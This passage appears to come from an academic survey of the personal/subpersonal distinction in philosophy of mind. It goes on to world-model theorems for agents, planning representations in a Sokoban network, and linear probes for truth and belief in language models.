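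Hurley's argument also depends more on how the agent is built than the argument about borrowed content does. An engineer could build a robot as a sandwich, with a camera system that passes a finished description to a planner, which controls the motors. Hurley's argument would have little force against someone who identified this robot's perceptions with states of its camera system, but de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble could still say that those states borrow their content from what the robot does. Neither argument rules out reducing perception to the whole loop of brain, body and environment.

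### A difference without a distinction

If facts about mechanisms bear on what a person perceives, the boundary between the levels may not be worth defending. In "Personal and Sub-personal: A Difference Without a Distinction" (2000), Bermúdez accepted that explanations by reasons differ from explanations by mechanisms, but doubted that explanations by reasons are self-contained. Most autonomists accept that mechanisms explain how a person is able to do something. He made the stronger claim that we sometimes need to cite mechanisms among the causes of what she does, even when nothing has gone wrong.

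A tennis player, for example, returns a serve because she wants to win the point, but this doesn't explain how her racket got to the right place in a fraction of a second. To explain that, we have to mention fast visual processing that she knows nothing about. An autonomist can reply that these are two questions, one about why she played the stroke and one about how her arm moved. But her skill lies largely in the details of the movement. If we attribute all of those details to her mechanisms, we can no longer credit her with most of what makes the stroke good.

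Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, goes further and recommends that philosophers stop using the distinction for humans. He collects twelve features that philosophers have associated with personal-level states, such as being conscious, belonging to whole organisms, featuring in everyday explanations and standing in rational relations to one another. Rupert thinks that no such list could establish a separate level of reality, since statues and train cars also differ in many ways without statues having a level of their own.

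Rupert does not deny that people have beliefs or conscious experiences. He expects the best models of behaviour may well include them, alongside states that nobody can introspect. In such a model, a conscious memory and an unconscious bias might both push a person towards the same choice, and a scientist could predict that choice without assigning the memory and the bias to different levels.

Rupert mainly objects to what he calls isolationist arguments, in which a philosopher dismisses a scientific finding because it concerns only the subpersonal level. One of his examples is a dispute about whether someone who sees a waterfall and someone who hallucinates one share a mental state. Theories of vision seem to posit inner states that both people could have. Lisa Miracchi accepts that there may be such states, but treats them as subpersonal bases of the ability to perceive, so they don't count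 as a shared experience. Rupert replies that this defence works only if we have scientific reasons to sort the causes of behaviour into two levels, and he finds none.

Autonomists and many of their critics agree that cognitive science should explain capacities we already know people to have, such as seeing. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, disputes this too. In his view, cognitive scientists try to model measurements, such as how quickly people respond or what shape they report. He has found no case in which they chose a model that fit the data worse because it suited some independent claim about persons. He compares them to physicists, who class two systems as oscillators because equations of the same form fit both, not on the basis of common sense.

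This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to know in advance what vision science must find. It is a weaker argument that descriptions of whole agents contribute nothing to that science. Before an experimenter can treat a key press as evidence about vision, she has to take it as the subject's answer to a question about what is on the screen, and exclude any trial on which the subject sneezed. Rupert allows that talk of capacities can help scientists design experiments and summarise results, but he denies that claims about capacities can count against a model. Yet whether a model passes may depend on which measurements it has to fit, and experimenters use agent-level descriptions to select those measurements. Rupert could answer that scientists can revise how they sort their measurements. If so, agent-level descriptions are fallible, but they may still contribute to the science.

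A recent dispute about motivation gives the distinction some practical use. Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach argued that the broad motives some psychologists use to explain behaviour, such as a need for competence, are black boxes whose workings nobody has specified. Jurjako (2025), in *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions*, replies that this criticism fails to separate personal from subpersonal explanations. If he is right, the distinction can keep psychologists from expecting one kind of explanation to do the job of the other. The distinction doesn't yet pass Rupert's test, because it hasn't helped anyone choose between two models of the same data.

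Rupert also considers McDowell's idea that what matters is an animal's competence in its environment. He agrees that how well frogs and humans cope with their surroundings is interesting, but says this alone doesn't give us a level of reality that we could investigate by common sense or reflection. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble can accept that. They need descriptions of what an agent does in its environment, which can come from experiments. They need not claim that philosophers have special access to the answers, so much of Rupert's case doesn't apply to their view.

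### A distinction between descriptions

One way to keep the distinction is to define it with fewer theoretical assumptions. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, separates thick versions of the distinction, which build in a theory of the mind, from thin ones that every side can accept. Hornsby and McDowell use a thick version, since for them calling an explanation personal already implies that it can't be reduced. Dänzer wants a thin one, so that people who disagree about the interface problem can at least state it in the same terms.

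Dänzer applies the distinction to descriptions first. An explanation has the form "P because Q", and is personal or subpersonal depending on the descriptions that replace P and Q. Drayson had instead defined personal explanations as those that cite earlier events, and subpersonal explanations as those that cite components. Dänzer's counterexample is Paul, who can identify flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This is clearly a personal explanation, but it explains Paul's ability by what he knows at the time and doesn't seem to cite any earlier event. Conversely, many subpersonal theories in cognitive science do cite earlier events, since they describe how one inner process leads to the next. John's stroke is also easier to classify on Dänzer's account. The event that explains his crash is in his brain, so the description that replaces Q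 is subpersonal.

Dänzer's definition depends on what a claim is *transparently* about, meaning what anyone who fully understood it would find it obvious that it was about:

- A claim is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions.
- A claim is subpersonal if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation.

Dänzer needs the word "transparently" because some functionalists think that "Paul believes that snow is white" is really a claim about Paul's internal organisation. Even if they are right, someone can fully understand the sentence and disagree with them, so the claim is personal either way. A less welcome result is that "Paul has a tear in his calf muscle" counts as subpersonal. Dänzer accepts this because he sees no uncontroversial way to separate the parts of the body that matter to the mind from those that don't.

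Rupert could accept all of this, and on Dänzer's account very little follows from it. The difference in subject matter raises the question of how the two kinds of claim are related, but answering it takes further argument. Dänzer adds that nobody can quickly show the distinction to be useless, since that would mean refuting every substantial argument that relies on it. This is an odd burden of proof, because we don't usually keep a concept until every argument that uses it has been refuted. But a distinction is worth keeping if it helps us ask a good question clearly, even if it does nothing else.

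### States that folk psychology recognises

Westfall wants the personal/subpersonal distinction to apply to states as well as descriptions. Drayson had warned that Fodor's theory of belief leaves no room for such a distinction between states. Westfall replies that most inner computational states would still not be beliefs on Fodor's theory, so we could distinguish the ones that are from the ones that aren't.

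It is harder to say what personal states have in common. People have pains, moods, skills, preferences and character traits as well as beliefs. These aren't all conscious, since a character trait need not be, and they aren't all rationally connected, since it makes little sense to ask what follows from a skill. Westfall calls this the plurality problem. He solves it by appealing to folk psychology, our everyday ability to understand one another, rather than to a feature of the states themselves. We use many different concepts in folk psychology, for many different purposes, and on his view a state is personal if it belongs to a kind we recognise there.

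Westfall compares this with money. A piece of metal is a dime because of how the mint produced it. It can be a dime only because people accept rules about what counts as one, but it is still really a dime. Similarly, John's extraversion is a real fact about him, and it is a *personal* fact because of how we understand people.

Implicit attitudes challenge this view. Psychologists introduced the term for attitudes that affect how we treat others without our noticing. If these attitudes are a new kind of state, folk psychology didn't include them, yet they seem to belong to the person. Westfall answers that they become personal as people learn to understand one another in these terms. He adds that when we imagine a society without the concept, we naturally keep using our own standards, so we still call its members' implicit attitudes personal.

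This explains the category's variety better than any single feature of the states could. But it doesn't support isolationist arguments. If a state counts as personal because of how we think about people, its being personal doesn't imply that it works differently from other states or that findings about the brain are irrelevant to it.

### One problem or several?

Drayson thinks that autonomists and functionalists have been talking past each other, because they mean different things by "personal" and "subpersonal". A 2026 conference abstract, *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, argues that they share a neutral distinction and give rival answers to the same interface problem. Its evidence is that Dennett himself gave three different answers in *Content and Consciousness*:

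- **Pain.** Dennett was an autonomist. When we turn from the person to her nerves, we stop talking about pain altogether.
- **Reasons.** He was close to Fodor. What makes something my real reason is that an event with the same content is among the inner causes of what I do.
- **Awareness.** He revised the everyday concept. He replaced it with two new ones, which still apply to whole persons but have subpersonal criteria. One requires that the person can report what she is aware of, and the other doesn't.

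This is good evidence that the distinction doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer. Dänzer also disputes Drayson's account of the history. On his reading, Dennett in 1969 let scientists ascribe content to events in the nervous system but rejected explanations that treat parts of the brain as little agents. Dennett accepted such explanations only later.

Dennett's example is weaker evidence that the answers are rivals. He held all three at once, which was consistent because they concerned different things. Perhaps, for example, pain resists reduction but reasons don't. According to the abstract, there are several legitimate ways of relating the levels, which fits better with the answers covering different cases than with their competing to cover every case.

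### Agents that folk psychology was not made for

Suppose a trained program balances a country's electricity supply by adjusting thousands of power stations and batteries every second. It copes well with storms and breakdowns, but it has no body, and its inner states may be unlike any we would ascribe to a person.

Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs. If we extend his standard from animals to the program, it has no beliefs for the norms of rationality to govern. His argument for autonomy would then not apply to it, and would give us no reason to expect more than an account of its mechanisms. Hurley was more generous to animals, arguing in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003) that they can act for reasons in one setting without being able to use them in others. She called such abilities islands of practical rationality. If we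 extend her idea to the program, it might have reasons for holding power in reserve and none about anything else.

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble apply their view to artificial agents, so if the program qualifies as an agent, they would explain it by its interactions with the supply network.

The implications of the other positions are inferences that their proponents do not draw. Rupert limits his conclusion to humans, but his reasoning suggests that engineers should use whatever variables best predict what the program does. A model could then include both "it expects a storm" and a measurement of the program's internal activity without assigning them to different levels. If the abstract is right that there are several ways to relate the levels, engineers might find that some of the program's abilities map neatly onto its components and others don't.

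Dänzer's definition leaves some claims about programs neither personal nor subpersonal. "The program is holding back power for the evening" is not transparently about the program's parts, but it isn't transparently about a mental event or an intentional action either, since someone could understand it and doubt that the program has intentions. We could cover such claims by borrowing an idea from de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, and count a claim as agent-level if it is transparently about an agent's dealings with its environment. This would make the definition less neutral, because people disagree about which systems are agents.

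On Westfall's account, a program whose states matched no everyday concept would have no personal states, however sophisticated it was. It could acquire some without changing if people came to understand such programs through new concepts that fitted its states. Westfall could say that only our classification would have changed, as when a 64-year-old becomes a pensioner because the government lowers the pension age. But engineers who want to know what the program is doing need concepts that fit it now. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble would tell them to base those concepts on what matters to the program's success in the supply network, whether or not anyone has ever used them to understand a person.

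## Does competent behaviour require an inner model of the world?

Beer's agent catches circles without containing anything that stands for a circle, but it has only one task. An agent that can follow many instructions might need to know how its world works. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. A regulator keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room.

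Conant and Ashby's proof showed less than this. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator could count as a "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense even if it did the same thing in every situation. Each group proves a new theorem, but they mean different things by "model". Such differences are common. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term applied to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that we can even view a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model.

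### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, the agent always has at least two actions, and it can reach any state from any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limit on their error.

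The agent receives goals as instructions. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action for each goal and history of events.

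An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if this holds for every goal of that depth or less:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as any agent could. The definition doesn't mention how the agent works or how anyone trained it. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

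|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

They extract the estimates by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes, and we want to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times in 50 pushes. The arm it raises shows which result it is aiming for.

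The robot should bet on more than k openings when k is small, and on at most k when k is large. We raise k one step at a time until the robot switches bets. A perfect robot switches at 15, the median number of openings in 50 pushes, and 15/50 is 0.3. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. Fifty pushes and a single arm-raise, which adds one more, therefore make a goal of depth 101. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (100 × 0.9)), or about 0.07, so our estimate will lie between 0.23 and 0.37. The same bound holds for a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, if it does so for goals up to depth 901. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, the bound for the first robot would be about 0.015, which is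 larger than the probability itself.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes. To choose well, it has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state at the next step, but not how likely that is. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whether the door always opened or never did.

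Beer's agent doesn't conflict with the theorem, because nobody can give it a new goal. It also senses very little of its environment, whereas Richens and colleagues assume an agent that senses all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops that assumption.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment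 is a fair test of the extraction, but it doesn't show whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Where is the recovered model?

Richens and colleagues infer that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because they determine its policy. This is true only in a weak sense. A policy covers what the agent would do under every instruction, and recovering a single probability, such as 0.3, can take dozens of hypothetical instructions. The agent need not be in any state that stands for 0.3 while it follows one of them.

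A robot could look up its first move in an enormous table with an entry for every goal. We would recover the same figure for the door from it, although no entry in the table is about how often the door opens. Such a table would be far too big to build for any interesting environment. A compact network probably has to work out many of its choices from some shared store of information, so the theorem gives us a good reason to look for one, but doesn't show that it exists. Richens and colleagues say they have shown neither that the agent uses the model nor what the agent knows.

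The procedure also depends on agent-level facts. We can conclude that 0.3 is the probability of the *door* opening only because we know which instructions are about the door and that the robot follows them well. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble could say that the recovered model therefore gets its content from what the robot can do. A representationalist can answer, as with the frog, that these facts are evidence for the content but don't constitute it.

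Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers that model, which seems to suit the representationalist better. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so we can't use it to show that competent agents must have one.

### Assigning beliefs to inner states

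Nathaniel Virgo and Martin Biehl start instead with a machine's inner states and ask what beliefs an observer could consistently assign to them. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, call such an assignment an interpretation map. They treat a belief as a set of probabilities. The map is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' theorem gives from the old belief and the input.

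One of their examples has three states. We can read it as a machine that finds out whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. In its starting state we assign heads a probability of 0.5. The machine can receive one of two inputs, and we assume that it receives input 1 only if the coin shows heads and input 2 only if it shows tails. When input 1 arrives, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(heads | input 1) = P(input 1 | heads) × P(heads) / P(input 1) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

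The machine moves to a second state, to which we have assigned certainty that the coin shows heads, so the map is consistent. The same holds for the third state and tails. If input 2 arrives while the machine is "certain" of heads, Bayes' theorem doesn't prescribe a new belief, because the belief we assigned gives that input zero probability. The map therefore stays consistent whatever the machine does next.

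The 2025 paper adds actions and replaces probabilities with sets of possibilities. In this version:

- r(x) is the action the agent takes in inner state x.
- u(x, s) is the agent's next state if it senses s.
- ψ(x) is the belief assigned to x, in the form of the set of states that the environment might be in.
- update(B, a, s) is the set of states that remain possible for someone who knew that the environment was in B, took action a and sensed s.

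The map ψ is consistent if, for every x and s:

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The agent is allowed to forget something it could have worked out, but not to rule out anything consistent with its evidence.

A thermostat with two states is small enough to check by hand. When it is on, the room warms by one degree at each step, and when it is off, the room cools by one degree. Its sensor then reads low at 19 degrees or less, high at 21 or more, and medium at 20. A low reading switches the thermostat on, a high reading switches it off, and a medium reading leaves it as it was. We assign these beliefs:

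- On: the room is at 19 or 20 degrees.
- Off: the room is at 20 or 21 degrees.

Suppose the thermostat is on. One step of heating takes a room at 19 or 20 degrees to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads high, the room must be at 21, and the thermostat switches off. The belief assigned to "off" includes 21, so the map passes this test, although the thermostat's state no longer records that the room is at exactly 21 degrees. The map passes for the other readings too. It would fail if "on" meant that the room is at exactly 20 degrees, because the room can cool to 19 while the thermostat is off, and the thermostat then switches on.

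These beliefs come from how the thermostat and room behave together. If the thermostat is on and the room is at 19 degrees, the pair moves to on and 20, then off and 21, then off and 20, and then back to on and 19. Virgo and colleagues call a set of such combinations a regulating set if the system never leaves it and the goal is met throughout. For each inner state, the belief is that the environment is in one of the states that occur with it in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that this way of mapping inner states to beliefs is always consistent, and that under it the agent always believes its goal is met. We can therefore interpret any successful regulator as having a model of its environment.

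This includes a doorstop. It has only one state, so the belief we assign to it never changes, however complicated the room is. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the model trivial, and see little reason to take it seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, because her beliefs change with each clue as she narrows down the suspects. Virgo and colleagues place Beer's agent somewhere between the two.

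### Does the belief belong to the state or to the interpretation?

Virgo and colleagues write that an agent's beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". An observer has to decide what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how to interpret it as doing so. For example, if we allow the room to range from 18 to 22 degrees, we can choose a larger regulating set, and "on" then means only that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees.

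The environment matters even more. Suppose we connect the same thermostat to a pump and a float in a water tank, so that "on" raises the water by a centimetre and "off" lets it fall by one. We can now interpret the same states as beliefs about the water level. Virgo and colleagues allow the observer to consider an environment that the agent isn't in, so we can interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about water even while it hangs on the wall. The example makes the same point as the visex and the audex, but is simple enough to allow a proof.

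Virgo and colleagues noted in 2021 that a machine's internal dynamics don't determine which of its consistent interpretations is correct. They left open whether something else might, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for. Millikan would appeal to evolutionary selection, and de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble to the environment the agent actually deals with. Either answer would let us say that the thermostat on the wall has states about temperature rather than water, if it has states about anything.

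However, the interpretation isn't arbitrary. Once we fix the environment and the goal, whether a map is consistent is a matter of fact, and an observer can get it wrong, as we did with "exactly 20 degrees". A belief assigned in this way seems to reflect a relation between the inner state and the environment that the observer doesn't create. But a doorstop also has such a relation to its environment, so it remains open whether the relation should be called "belief".

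The two theorems concern different parts of knowing the world. Richens and colleagues recover a model of how the environment changes, assuming that the agent can observe the environment's current state. Virgo and colleagues attribute to the agent beliefs about that state, while the observer supplies the account of how it changes. Because they require the agent to succeed at only one goal, their result covers far more agents, but the model may be trivial. Richens and colleagues require success at many goals, so their model must be approximately accurate.

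Neither result fully supports representationalism. Virgo and colleagues attach beliefs to particular inner states, but only relative to an observer's choices. Richens and colleagues recover a model that depends much less on such choices, but they don't attach it to any inner state. To find a state that has content and plays a causal role in the agent, someone has to examine the mechanism.

### A network that plans its moves

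Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a neural network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. A careless push can make it impossible to get a box to a target, so planning ahead helps. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. It has three layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million moves.

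They guessed that if the network plans, it might keep track of two things about each square of the grid:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

To test this, Bush and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Each layer of the network has 32 activations for every square. The simplest probe used only a square's 32 activations to choose among the five possible answers, so it had 160 adjustable numbers. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Because "never" is the right answer for so many squares, they scored the probes with a measure that weights the five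 answers equally. The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board.

That comparison is important because a probe may compute an answer that the network doesn't contain. Richens and colleagues warn that with such methods it can be unclear whether a model is in the agent, the probe or both. A probe with 160 adjustable numbers can't compute much. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved its score, so the information about a square seems to be stored at the corresponding place in the network.

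When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In one game it started on an obvious route, abandoned it because it was blocked, and found a longer one. By intervening on the activations that represent the plan, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan of their choosing. The activations that the probes read therefore also affect what the agent does.

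The theorems can't provide this kind of evidence. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also doesn't cover this network, because the network only ever has one goal and some moves in Sokoban can't be undone. The result is limited to one network and one game, but it shows that a network can develop inner states that guide its behaviour by representing what will happen later, even if nobody designed it to do so.

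Both concepts are defined by what the agent will do in its environment. Bush and colleagues point out that we can't tell which answer is right for a square until we have watched the agent play the rest of the game. This gives De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble a very clear example of researchers using agent-level concepts to say what inner states are about. Shea could accept this and still hold that the states have content of their own, since their correlation with future pushes helps to explain how the agent solves the puzzle.

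The abandoned route shows that the definitions don't quite capture that content. While the network was exploring the route, the probe indicated that the agent *would* push the box that way, but it never did. The activations were false if they were a prediction, but involved no error if they were a plan the agent was considering. We have reason to prefer the second description because the network revises these activations when a route is blocked and acts on them when a route is clear. A representationalist can describe all of this as processing inside the network, but to explain why it amounts to considering a plan, she has to mention the boxes, the targets and what the agent is trying to do with them.

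## Can a language model's beliefs be found among its inner states?

Bush and colleagues could check their Sokoban probes by watching where the boxes went. Researchers have also used probes on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to try to find out whether a model takes a sentence to be true, which is harder to check. An inner state that functions as a belief would give representationalists a particular state with both a content and a causal role, which the theorems about world models could not provide.

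Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, place the search for a model's beliefs among its inner states within a programme called propositional interpretability, for which they cite the philosopher David Chalmers (2025). Believing that the shop has milk and wanting it to have milk are two attitudes to the same proposition. The programme explains what a language model does by attributing such attitudes to it, much as we explain a person's actions by what they believe and want. Its supporters hope these attributions will help people predict a model, steer it and decide when to trust it. Most supporters look for the attitudes among the model's activations.

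### How a probe works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in one layer after another, bringing in information from earlier tokens. It then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. Any information about the text that the model uses for this prediction has to reach the last token, so researchers usually examine the lists at that token.

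Friedman and Duede use the example "China is bigger than the Vatican". A researcher gives this sentence to the model, copies the last token's activations at one layer and labels them "true". She does the same with "Russia is smaller than Hungary", which she labels "false", and with many more sentences. She then trains a probe on the labelled activations. A common kind, the linear probe, computes:

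P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

- h is the list of activations.
- w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. We can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations.
- b is a single number that shifts the total up or down.
- σ is the function from Beer's network, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

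Training adjusts w and b so that the probe labels as many sentences correctly as possible. The probe receives the activations but not the sentence, so it can succeed only if the activations for true and false sentences differ in some regular way.

The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) scores a probe by the chance that it rates a random true sentence above a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also checks whether two tasks share a truth direction by measuring the angle between their directions and applying the probe for one task to the other. A probe that works only on sentences like those in its training set may have picked up something other than truth.

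According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a probe of this kind can detect whether a model *believes* a new statement. But the labels record what is true, because nobody has an independent list of what the model believes. The researcher has to assume the model believes the obvious truths in her training set. If the probe later classifies a true sentence as false, she can't tell from its output alone whether the model or the probe is mistaken.

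### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an inner state must do to count as a belief. They first give a reason to look inside the model. We can measure a person's confidence by offering her bets, but a language model can't collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them. However, researchers can read all of its activations, change any of them, and restart it from exactly the same state.

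Some critics say that a language model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards it for predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system is rewarded for with how it gets the reward. Evolution favoured humans who left more offspring, and humans came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. On this view, a language model could have beliefs, but whether it does is an empirical question.

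Their four conditions are matters of degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about questions to which we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the contents fit together. A model that believes a sentence should disbelieve its negation, rephrasing should make no difference, and the reading should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
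- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model uses the state as a belief when it works out what to output.

Of the four requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, only use directly concerns what the whole system does. To test it, researchers change an inner state and see whether the output changes in a fitting way. Suppose we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. Accuracy is indirectly connected with behaviour, and is required because true beliefs should help to explain the model's success. Coherence compares inner states with one another. Uniformity is partly for our benefit, since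 a model could track truth in a different way for every subject, but we would then struggle to read its beliefs.

Use is also the hardest condition to test. If researchers edit a representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more likely than "are". If they edit a state that may be a belief, the result they should expect depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but lead them to say opposite things. We therefore need some idea of the model's aims before we can say that it uses a state *as a belief*. This is the kind of dependence on the agent level that de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble had in mind.

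The conditions also leave out what makes the state about China. Herrmann and Levinstein set questions of reference aside, and a researcher using a probe takes the content from the English sentence she put in. A successful probe shows at most that the model marks the sentence as true. If the mark gets its content from that sentence, and the sentence gets its meaning from English speakers, then the mark's content derives from those speakers and not from the model.

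### From one truth direction to two

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled sentences and got high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Guessing would have given about 50%.

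Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels by relying on coherence. If a direction stands for truth, a sentence and its negation should get probabilities that add up to one. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too. Many properties besides truth nearly meet this requirement, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that large enough models do have a clear linear structure for truth. Directions found with one set of sentences often worked for others, and changing the activations along them could make a model treat a true statement as false. But the direction sometimes differed even between statements about cities and the negations of those statements. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed a solution with two directions. One is a general truth direction, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or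 negated. We can write the idea like this:

h ≈ m + τg + τpq

- m is the average activation.
- τ is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false.
- p is 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated.
- g is the general truth direction.
- q is the direction whose effect reverses under negation.

In a training set without negations, p is always 1, so the probe can't separate g from q and is likely to learn their sum, g + q. In negated sentences, truth moves the activations along g − q instead. If g and q are at right angles and equally long, then (g + q) · (g − q) = 0, so the probe's score on negated sentences doesn't depend on their truth, and the probe is no more accurate than chance. This could explain the early failures. It also means that a failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks a general way of marking truth.

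Friedman and Duede think that a truth "subspace" counts against calling these states beliefs, because having a whole direction for truth that we rarely used would be very unlike our own mental life. This inference seems hasty, since we don't know how many directions a human brain uses to mark truth, and belief depends on what a state does rather than on how many numbers it takes to describe it. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a uniform representation may look more complicated as methods improve.

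### Testing all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the whole list. They trained controlled linear probes on activations from the residual stream, the running record for each token that every layer reads and adds to, and from single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes across datasets, was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes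 on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal functionalism.

The most serious shortfall is the moderate coherence. Anyone who shares Davidson's view of rationality could accept all these results and still require more coherence. The evidence of uniformity also needs care, because training on varied data selects a direction that works for all of that data. The existence of such a direction is a real fact about the model, but a direction found with one subject that also worked for the others would be better evidence that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects.

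Changing a model's answers by steering an inner state may not show that the state is a belief. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) denies that probes and steering vectors target concepts, and relates probe scores to the answers a model gives. Suppose we ask a model whether a statement is true, and some inner state merely prepares it to write "True". A probe could read that state accurately, and changing the state would change the answer. To rule this out, we need tasks like the one with the umbrella, where the truth of a sentence matters but the model doesn't have to say whether it is true.

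### Black or white, mine or yours

A probe can find only what its labels cover. The best-known example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. The model was given no information about the board or the rules, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues' probes used the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein use the model as a case study in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) to argue that language models represent the world.

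Those probes were non-linear, so they could do some computation themselves. Linear probes did much worse with the same labels. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", depending on whether it belonged to the player about to move, and linear probes worked well.

The colour labels and the ownership labels contain the same facts if you know whose turn it is. When Black is about to move, "mine" means black, and when White is about to move, it means white. To get colours from a record of ownership, a probe has to reverse its reading every turn. A linear probe can't do this, because it can only add its evidence about the turn to its evidence about the disc. The linear probe therefore failed on colours because of how the network stores the position, not because the network lacks the information.

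The rules of Othello explain why storing ownership is useful. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. A network that tracks ownership can apply the same rule on every turn. So the researchers understood what the states were about once they considered the network's task, just as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban. This supports the modest part of the borrowed-content thesis, that we need a description of what the whole system does to say what its parts represent.

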